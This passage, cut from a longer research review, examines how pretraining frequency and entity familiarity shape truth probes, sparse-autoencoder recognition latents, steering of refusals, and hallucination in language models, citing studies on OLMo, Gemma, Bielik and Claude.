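Even so, page views are an unreliable measure of exposure for the subjects used in tests of rare facts. If an experimenter picks "rare" subjects by page views, some may have appeared in the training text hundreds of times and others hardly at all. If a probe then gives low scores to true sentences about some of these subjects, it may be detecting a difference in exposure that page views miss. The same problem affects attempts to control for popularity statistically. In the Polish study of graded familiarity, for example, a familiarity score from the hidden state still predicted errors after accounting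 for page views, but part of that remaining effect could be due to exposure that page views didn't capture.

When the pretraining corpus is closed, a model's own popularity judgments may be an alternative way to estimate exposure (bottom row of the table). Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B which entity was more popular in every pair of the same type, then built a ranking from its choices. The ranking matched exposure better than page views did, but its correlation with exposure among rare entities was only 0.31.

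Other stand-ins also have problems:

- **Other Wikipedia statistics.** Among rivers, Braslavski and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between page views, the number of edits and the number of incoming links. Agreement was weaker elsewhere, and they warn that these measures are not interchangeable.
- **Frequency in Wikipedia's own text.** *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views with how often names occur in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. The Spearman correlation is only 0.35. The number of facts pointing to an entity in a knowledge graph does slightly worse, at 0.31.
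- **The probability of the name.** *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that page views correlate with the probability a model gives to an entity's name, at 0.70 on average across 22 models. But that probability also depends on how ordinary the words in the name are.

Researchers could also apply counts from an open corpus to a closed model. Nik Khah tested how well two open corpora agree, using 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels. The correlation between the sentences' counts in OLMo-mix and in the Pile was just 0.15. OLMo-mix contained roughly 100 copies of one sentence from *Moby Dick*, while the Pile contained about 10. Counts for names probably transfer better, because the count for a sentence depends mostly on how many copies of one book a corpus contains.

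The two corpora do agree about sentences with more than roughly a thousand copies, because these are famous lines that people quote everywhere. Nik Khah argues that exposure and fame are indistinguishable at that level. Something similar probably applies to the best-known people and places, so comparing corpora is unlikely to show whether a model's response to "Barack Obama" comes from repetition or from something else that famous subjects share.

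### How frequency changes the representation

Counting shows what text a model was trained on, but a probe uses only the model's hidden states. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of frequency in those states. They studied linear relational embeddings, which approximate how a model gets from a subject to an object.

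Suppose a model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and continues with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the hidden state of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt and $F$ covers many layers of non-linear computation. A linear relational embedding replaces all of this with one matrix and one vector:

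$$F(s,c) \approx W s + b, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\!\left[F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\right].$$

The derivative $\partial F/\partial s$ measures how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. The averages are over eight examples of the relation, and Merullo and colleagues also multiply $W$ by a constant because the raw average is too small. If the approximation is good, the same $W$ and $b$ work for every musician, so applying them to Cat Stevens gives "guitar".

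Each test uses the embedding to edit one subject's hidden state, with the aim of making the model name another subject's object. For example, an edit to "Miles Davis" might aim to make the model answer "guitar". The embedding's causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

The co-occurrence counts come from reconstructed batches of OLMo's training text. A subject and object co-occurred if both appeared in the same training sequence. Separate counts cover the text used up to each of eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They include about 10,500 names and other terms from 25 types of factual relation, such as a country's capital or a person's mother.

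The causality score correlated strongly with the average number of subject–object co-occurrences in a relation (0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). In OLMo-7B, relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences had an average causality score above 0.9, whether they reached that number early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

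These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn a fact. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%. A model can therefore store rare facts without representing them in this simple linear form. If truth probes depend on similar linear structure, they could miss some rare facts that the model can recall, but this result covers only linear relational embeddings and does not test truth probes.

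Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from a model's representations how often an object occurred in the training text. As inputs to a regression model, they used the probability of the right answer and measures of how well the linear embedding worked for each example. For relations not used in fitting, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. On their own, the probability of the answer and the language model's accuracy did little better than guessing. The typical error was a factor of about 8 with the linear measures and 67 without them.

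Some predictions were far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but a regression fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

Predictions of how often a subject and object occurred together were barely better than always guessing the average. The average was hard to beat because most pair counts were similar, so this result does not show that models hold no information about pair frequency. A truth probe also could not read the object's frequency directly from these features, because they measure how well a linear map fits many hidden states and a probe takes only one hidden state at a time as input.

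### Does frequency cause the difference?

Frequency and representation could be correlated because frequent facts are also simpler or better documented. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to test for a causal effect. They trained small models of 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each stage of training, they checked whether the models' choices followed the frequency of the names, the order of the names in the question, or the right answer.

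Models trained on ordinary text plus 0.1% worked comparisons went through three phases. They first chose the more frequent name, then favoured the country in one position in the question, and finally chose the right country. The first phase peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000, and the models began to compare correctly at around step 2,500. When the researchers selected text that mentioned each country about equally often, the first phase became much weaker and the models learned the right answers sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, so frequency may not account for the whole effect.

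The larger OLMo-2 models showed the same order without any added comparisons. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. But frequency is often useful evidence when the question asks for the larger item. For example, countries with more mentions tend to have larger areas, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of mentions and area.

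The small models never completely lost their frequency bias. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. Chan and colleagues measured the models' answers rather than their hidden states, so the results do not show what a probe would detect at each stage.

Frequency can also affect whether a model accepts a fact it has accepted in another form. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. He et al. found this pattern across four relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage and shared borders. Models accepted more facts when the frequent name came before the rare one. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference.

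The two Maradona sentences are equally true and contain the same pair of names. How often the names occur together is therefore the same for both and cannot explain why the model accepts only one. A model's representation of pair familiarity probably depends on which name comes first.

### Where could a truth direction come from?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false sentences about animals perfectly. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers lowered the AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.58, which suggests that truth directions come from training and not just from the wording of the test sentences. But a model with random weights has not become familiar with any names or pairs either, so this control cannot show whether the trained model's direction represents truth or familiarity.

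Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model that shows one way a truth direction could form. Each training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, representing two subjects, each followed by an attribute (for example, "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British"). With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random, so if the first attribute is wrong, the second is random too.

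This gives the model a reason to detect errors. Suppose it has memorized the correct attribute for every subject, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ attributes to choose from. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is assign a probability of about $\rho$ to the correct second attribute and spread the rest evenly over the alternatives. When $|\mathcal{A}|$ is large, its average loss on the second attribute is approximately

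$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}} \approx H_2(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|, \qquad H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

If it checks the first pair, it can predict the second attribute with certainty in true examples and guess only in false ones. Its loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{check}} = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|.$$

The saving is $H_2(\rho)$. This equals one bit per example when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

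In the simplest version, the model checks the first pair by subtraction. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. Write $e$ for the vector that represents a token as input and $u$ for the one that represents it as output. After reading $x$ and $y$, the model adds a vector of this form to its hidden state:

$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big),$$

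where the four coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the correct attribute, then $g^{-1}(y) = x$ and $g(x) = y$, so the terms partly cancel and the vector is shorter. Its squared length is smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. The model then rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length. After a true pair, less of that length is taken up by $\zeta$, so the remaining parts grow and the model predicts the second attribute more confidently. The rescaling also makes true and false pairs linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without it, no linear probe could separate them at the first attribute.

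A less restricted version, trained with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. At that point, it predicted the correct second attribute just as confidently in false examples as in true ones. A linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after a false first pair. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999 delayed the separation but did not prevent it. When every training example was true, no separation emerged in this version.

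Small transformers went through the same phases when trained on pairs of simple English sentences, again either both true or both false. There is also some evidence of this behaviour in a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B, which gave the correct answer a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones, by a factor of about 4.6 in one comparison. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again.

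The explanation requires falsehoods to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels indicate whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The clustering may therefore partly reflect articles about cancelled or denied events, which makes it weaker evidence that false claims appear together.

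### Is frequency a confound or the evidence?

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. With $\rho = 0.99$ and 512 attributes, the correct attribute follows its subject about 50,000 times as often as any particular wrong one. A table of pair counts would therefore separate true from false as well as any probe. If a truth direction can form under these conditions, it is unclear whether a probe's sensitivity to frequency is a flaw.

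On one reading, frequency is a confound because the probe detects how strongly the model associates a subject with an object. The probe's score would then rise with $n(x,y)$, the number of times the two occurred together, and would usually be higher for true sentences because true pairs are usually more common.

On the other reading, frequency is the evidence from which a model learns what is true. A model can learn about the world only from its training text, so it learns the capital of France from the answer found in most texts. Once it has learned an answer $\hat{g}(x)$, the probe detects whether a sentence agrees with that answer. The number of mentions affects whether the model learns the fact, but it should matter little afterwards.

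In the invented counts, "Paris" co-occurs with "Poland" 300 times and "Gorzów" does so 50 times. A probe that detects association should therefore score "Paris is in Poland" above "Gorzów is in Poland". A probe that detects agreement with a learned answer should score the Gorzów sentence higher, provided the model has learned where Gorzów is.

The readings make different predictions in several cases:

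| Test | If frequency is a confound | If frequency is the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True facts that the model can recall, from rare to common | scores rise with the pair count | scores are about equally high |
| False claims about pairs that often occur together | high scores | low scores, if the model has learned the right answer |
| During training | separation appears as soon as the model associates the pairs | separation may appear well after the model has memorized the facts |
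| A myth that is more common in the text than its correction | high score | high score |

Popular myths cannot settle the dispute, because both readings predict high scores for them.

The delay in the toy model favours the evidence reading. By batch 1,000, the model had memorized which attribute goes with each subject, but a linear probe could not yet detect whether a pair was correct. The separation appeared only when the model began to use the comparison. Entity familiarity cannot explain the separation either, because every subject was equally common.

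The toy model has only one relation, so an attribute that often occurs with a subject is always the right answer. Real text often mentions Obama with Chicago, and a model has to distinguish these mentions from statements about his birthplace. The toy model cannot show whether a truth direction in a real model captures that distinction.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when the correct answer has no advantage in frequency. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability,

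$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum covers every error that the experiment could have generated. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution received 48.8%, and the shortfall from 50% came mainly from differences in length. But under a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution received 55.6%.

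So frequency alone does not determine which answers a model favours. A model can favour correct answers because they fit a pattern that also holds in other problems, but it may favour a consistent set of false answers just as much. This fits the evidence reading if "evidence" includes agreement between many statements as well as repetition of one. Krestnikov measured the probabilities that small models assign to solutions, so the experiment does not show whether a truth probe would behave the same way.

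Both readings may be partly right. The models in the comparison experiments learned to give correct answers but kept some bias towards frequent names. A probe's score could similarly reflect both agreement with a learned answer and familiarity with the pair. To estimate how much each contributes, a researcher could take true facts that a model can recall and check how much the probe's scores still rise with the pair count. The counts would have to come from the model's training text, because page views are least reliable for the rare facts that the estimate depends on.

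## How does a model register that it recognizes a name?

Researchers have found a signal of entity familiarity in models' hidden states. It appears by the last token of the name, before the model generates any of its answer. It is less clear whether the signal indicates only that the name appeared in the training data or that the model can answer questions about the person.

### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

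Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built an early probe for this purpose, called KEEN. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the hidden states of the name's last token at three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and averaged them into one vector $z$ after rescaling. The probe predicts

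$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z),$$

and training fits $\theta$ so that $\hat{y}$ is close to the share of questions about that subject that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B answered 12 questions about George Washington with an accuracy of 0.67, so the target for his name is 0.67.

For subjects held out of the probe's training, KEEN's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, while Wikipedia page views correlated with it at 0.32 at most. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the KEEN scores of those entities rose. The spelling of the names hadn't changed, so the probe must have detected something the model had learned.

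A KEEN score applies to the subject as a whole. If a biography of Washington includes the true claim that he was the first president of the United States and the false claim that he studied at the College of William and Mary, the same score covers both.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Researchers can also search for a recognition signal with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each hidden state into a few ingredients from a large dictionary. Its first half turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of activations $a(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each activation by a fixed direction $d_j$ and adds up the results:

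$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the error in rebuilding the hidden state, and the second counts the activations that are not zero. Training therefore favours descriptions that use few dictionary entries, and many entries each end up responding to one recognizable thing. Researchers call the dictionary entries latents, and a latent is active on a token if its activation is above zero. Training needs no labels, including labels for which names are known.

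Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that are active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

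These labels apply to whole entities and depend on whether the model answers questions about them correctly. Suppose the training text mentioned a song hundreds of times but rarely said who wrote it or when. The model might then fail every question, and the song would be labeled unknown even though its title was familiar. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also guess some attributes of an entity it knows nothing about. "Known" here means that the model can recall some facts about the entity, which is distinct from having seen the name in training, though the two usually occur together.

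For each latent $j$, they calculated the share of known entities on which it is active, $f_j^{\text{known}}$, and the share of unknown ones, $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$. The separation score is the difference:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a known-entity score of 0.8. If we classify entities only by whether the latent is active, the AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.8) = 0.9$.

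A latent might work for films but not for cities, so Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on the four kinds of entity and ranked the latents by their lowest scores. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four kinds were also concentrated in the middle layers.

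The top known-entity latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often. The songs are real, so misspelled or odd names cannot fully explain when the latents are active.

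The separation is far from perfect, though. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the two published latents on 800 entities not used to select them. The AUROC was 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Researchers can choose names by how famous they are, which avoids labels based on the model's answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this for four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The prompt asked, in Polish, for one sentence on who or what the name referred to. Brzezinka took all the main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.

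As well as training a linear probe, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's activity was. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in a layer, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The inverse participation ratio, IPR, is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. The entropy $S$ is low when activity is concentrated and high when it is spread out. Computing these measures doesn't require labelled examples, but choosing the best layer does. The idea behind them was that retrieving a memory would activate a small set of neurons, while making something up would spread the activity more widely.

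For athletes, the better of the two measures gave these AUROCs:

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Across all four domains and every model size, the AUROC was 0.95–1.00 for separating famous from invented names and 0.96–1.00 for separating famous from obscure ones. The trained probe reached 0.99–1.00 for separating famous from invented names.

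Picking the best layer inflates such scores, especially with only 84 names in each comparison. Brzezinka therefore repeated the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels. The best layer reached about 0.70 to 0.74 or higher by chance in one shuffle out of twenty, and the scores for famous names are well above that level.

The comparison between famous and obscure names is the stronger evidence, because both groups are real. If the measures detected only familiarity, the values in the last column should be close to 0.5, since the models presumably know almost nothing about the obscure or invented names. The higher values suggest that the invented names' spelling also affects the hidden states, or that some obscure names are slightly familiar.

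The signal carried over well between domains, with probes trained on one and tested on another averaging an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The worst result was 0.64, for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes. The prompt asked "what is" for cities and "who is" for people, so Brzezinka repeated part of the test with the same question for both. A probe trained on writers then separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly, but probes trained on cities still did less well on writers.

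*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, by the same author, examines whether recognition comes in degrees. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish names, split into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, a probe learned to separate the most popular names from the invented ones and then scored all the real names. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these scores and page views, averaged over the four domains.

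| Family | Polish training | Models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish from the start | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Polish text added to existing models | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | part of a multilingual mix | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | part of a multilingual mix | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Size alone made little difference. The correlation for Qwen3 was 0.08 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 with 14 billion. The correlation rose after the extra Polish training in both PLLuM models that allow a comparison, from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM counterpart. We would expect this if the probe detects how much the model has read about each name.

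The low correlations for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 do not show that these models recognize names in an all-or-nothing way. Polish page views may be a poor guide to how often a name appears in their mostly non-Polish training text. Page views also rank obscure names badly, as Mozafari and colleagues found with OLMo, and this limits how strongly any familiarity score can correlate with page views.

Probes on the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models still separated real from invented names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. But a classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much of this result. The probe's AUROC for Bielik-11B was 0.93.

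### From recognition to refusal

A signal that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means changing a hidden state while the model is running:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

Here, $d_j$ is the direction of the known-entity or unknown-entity latent, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They added the direction, scaled to about twice the length of the hidden state, at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the user's question. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it could not answer.

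Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

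The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training taught it to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used a recognition signal the model already had.

The same directions affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads move facts about the entity, such as a film's director, from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention, even for known names, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. Recognition may therefore affect whether the model retrieves facts about an entity, as well as whether it answers or refuses.

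Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default. One group of features, which are similar to latents, is active whenever a user asks a question and pushes the model to reply that it lacks the information. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them strongly enough, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

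Recognizing a name can also suppress the default refusal by mistake when the model does not know the fact in question. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Its known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The account also rests on few examples, and the changes to the features had to be large compared with the features' usual activity.

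*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* provides a more systematic steering test, on Gemma-4-12B and the Polish athletes from Brzezinka's first study. The familiarity direction $d$ is the difference of means between the famous names and the obscure and invented ones, scaled to length 1. At layer 30, the experiment added

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\, d,$$

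where 3,840 is the number of values in the hidden state. With $\alpha = -24$, which pushes towards "unfamiliar", the refusal rate for famous athletes rose from 24% to 100%. With $\alpha = +8$, it fell from 73% to zero for obscure and invented athletes, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish and often turned the output into nonsense.

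These additions are about 39% and 13% of the hidden state's length, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used. But the experiment applied them at every token of the text, including the answer, and tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group used to calculate it. It also covered only one model and one kind of name.

In many models, recognizing a name has no effect on whether the model refuses to answer. In Brzezinka's first study, the four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, and only two were refusals. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompt, refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. So a model can invent biographies even when its hidden states contain a near-perfect recognition signal.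 Gemma-4's refusals do not depend on familiarity alone. In the later study, it refused 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities.

### Do models rely on this signal in normal use?

Large changes can affect a model in ways that never occur when it runs normally. Che and Li therefore tested the published latents at the values they usually take. They first repeated the original steering on Gemma 2 2B, which raised the share of unknown-entity questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Next, they set the unknown-entity latent, at the name's last token only, to a value near the top 5% of those seen without steering. The share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting the latent as high as the published steering does, still at that one token, raised the share by 12 points.

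They also copied values between matched questions. Let $A_{\text{known}}$ and $A_{\text{unknown}}$ be the rates at which the model declines questions about known and unknown entities. Let $A_{\text{copy}}$ be the rate for known entities after each one receives the signal's value from an unknown entity. The share of the natural gap that the copied value reproduces is

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{copy}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}}.$$

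A second test copies values the other way and measures how much of the gap disappears. Che and Li tested the two latents as well as difference-of-means directions between known and unknown entities.

| Signal | Natural gap | Gap reproduced by "unknown" values | Gap removed by "known" values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 28 points | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 28 points | 5% | 20% |
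| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 28 points | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B | 45 points | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent has an effect clearly different from zero. The difference-of-means directions do matter at natural values, but in opposite ways in the two models. In Llama, copying in the value from an unknown entity nearly reproduced the normal rate of declining, while removing it from an unknown entity changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had more effect than copying it in.

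Recognition is therefore causal in the sense that intervening on it changes whether a model answers. This doesn't show that the model normally uses a particular latent or direction to decide whether to answer, and the evidence that it uses the two best-known latents is weak.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports on directions that control refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the model's hidden state along these directions changed how it began its reply but not which facts it could recall. A push towards refusal turned most made-up answers into sentences that began like refusals, but only about a third of these continued as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state gave the same share. A push the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left the originally correct answers intact.

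### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Brzezinka's first study measured recognition and accuracy on the same 42 famous athletes. Each model answered the question about each athlete five times, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. Recognition was already close to perfect in the smallest model, but accuracy was not:

| Bielik model | All five answers right, strict grading | All five answers right, lenient grading |
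|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A typical error gave the right person and sport but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are probably too low, because the grader could also fail answers cut off at the length limit. The lenient grading, which allowed missing details and cut-off answers, shows the same rise with size.

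Near-perfect scores at every size show that even models far too small to answer reliably about a person can recognize the person's name. Recognition may still improve as models grow, because telling famous from invented names is too easy a test to reveal the improvement.

If the recognition signal also contained information about accuracy, it would separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. The results were inconsistent. With lenient grading, the linear probe on Bielik-11B had an AUROC of 0.93, but only nine athletes were in the "wrong" group. On Bielik-7B it scored 0.71, below the 0.82 from a single shuffle of the labels. It scored 0.58 on the 1.5B model, which had the most even split, with 23 athletes wrong and 19 right. The concentration measures mostly scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and several of their best results came from the first layers, where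 they probably reflect noise. A sample of 42 names is too small to rule out a weak signal of correctness.

Brzezinka also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. It predicted which of all 126 athletes a model would describe correctly, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But this test includes the obscure and invented athletes, so recognition alone should do well on it. Suppose a score is 1 for every famous athlete and 0 for everyone else, and every answer about the others counts as wrong. For Bielik-11B, the score covers all 19 athletes in the right group and 23 of the 107 in the wrong group. Its AUROC is

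$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 - \tfrac{23}{107}\right) \approx 0.89.$$

The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B model, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 for semantic entropy. In all three cases, a name's fame alone predicts correct answers better than semantic entropy does.

Brzezinka is the sole author of both studies, which use Polish names, and the first has only 42 names per group. Claude models did nearly all the grading. In the later study, a model from another developer regraded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90% of them. A smaller version of the first study, run on Gemma-4, also found that recognition exceeded accuracy, although the recognition signal was weaker. The exact figures may not hold for other languages or larger models, but grading errors can't easily explain such a large gap between recognition and accuracy.

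Results from Gemma 2 support the same conclusion. Ferrando and colleagues needed a separate search to find a latent that predicted whether the model's answer would be right. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the best such latent had an AUROC of 0.73 and was most active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information.

Che and Li compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Gemma 2 2B was 11 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state of the common name into the question with the alias recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity latent recovered none of it. The hidden state at the name therefore contained information that helped the model answer, and the known-entity latent did not carry that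 information.

A probe that reads the end of a question also gives every answer to that question the same score. With lenient grading, Bielik-11B described eight of the famous athletes correctly in three or four out of five answers each, and such a probe could not have picked out the answers with errors. A probe can detect recognition in a model's hidden states, and recognition can change whether the model answers, but recognizing a name does not mean the model knows a given fact about it.

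## Do probes catch falsehoods about famous subjects?

Probes catch far fewer wrong answers when the model relied on what it learned about the subject, and these errors mostly concern well-known people. The main evidence comes from Cheang and colleagues, who sorted two models' wrong answers by how much each answer depended on the subject and tested probes on each group.

An associated hallucination is a wrong answer driven by a strong learned link to the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. An unassociated hallucination relies little on anything the model learned about the subject, as when it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston.

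### Sorting the wrong answers

The test questions are about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so Obama's birthplace is an illustration rather than an actual test question. Cheang and colleagues left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name, and locations because a city, a state and a country might all be acceptable answers.

In a prompt such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is", attention carries information about Biden to the last token, "is", where the model predicts the answer. To measure how much an answer depends on the subject, the researchers blocked attention from the subject to the last token and checked how much the model's predictions changed.

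Let $P(v)$ be the probability the model normally gives to each possible next token $v$, and $Q(v)$ the probability with attention blocked. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

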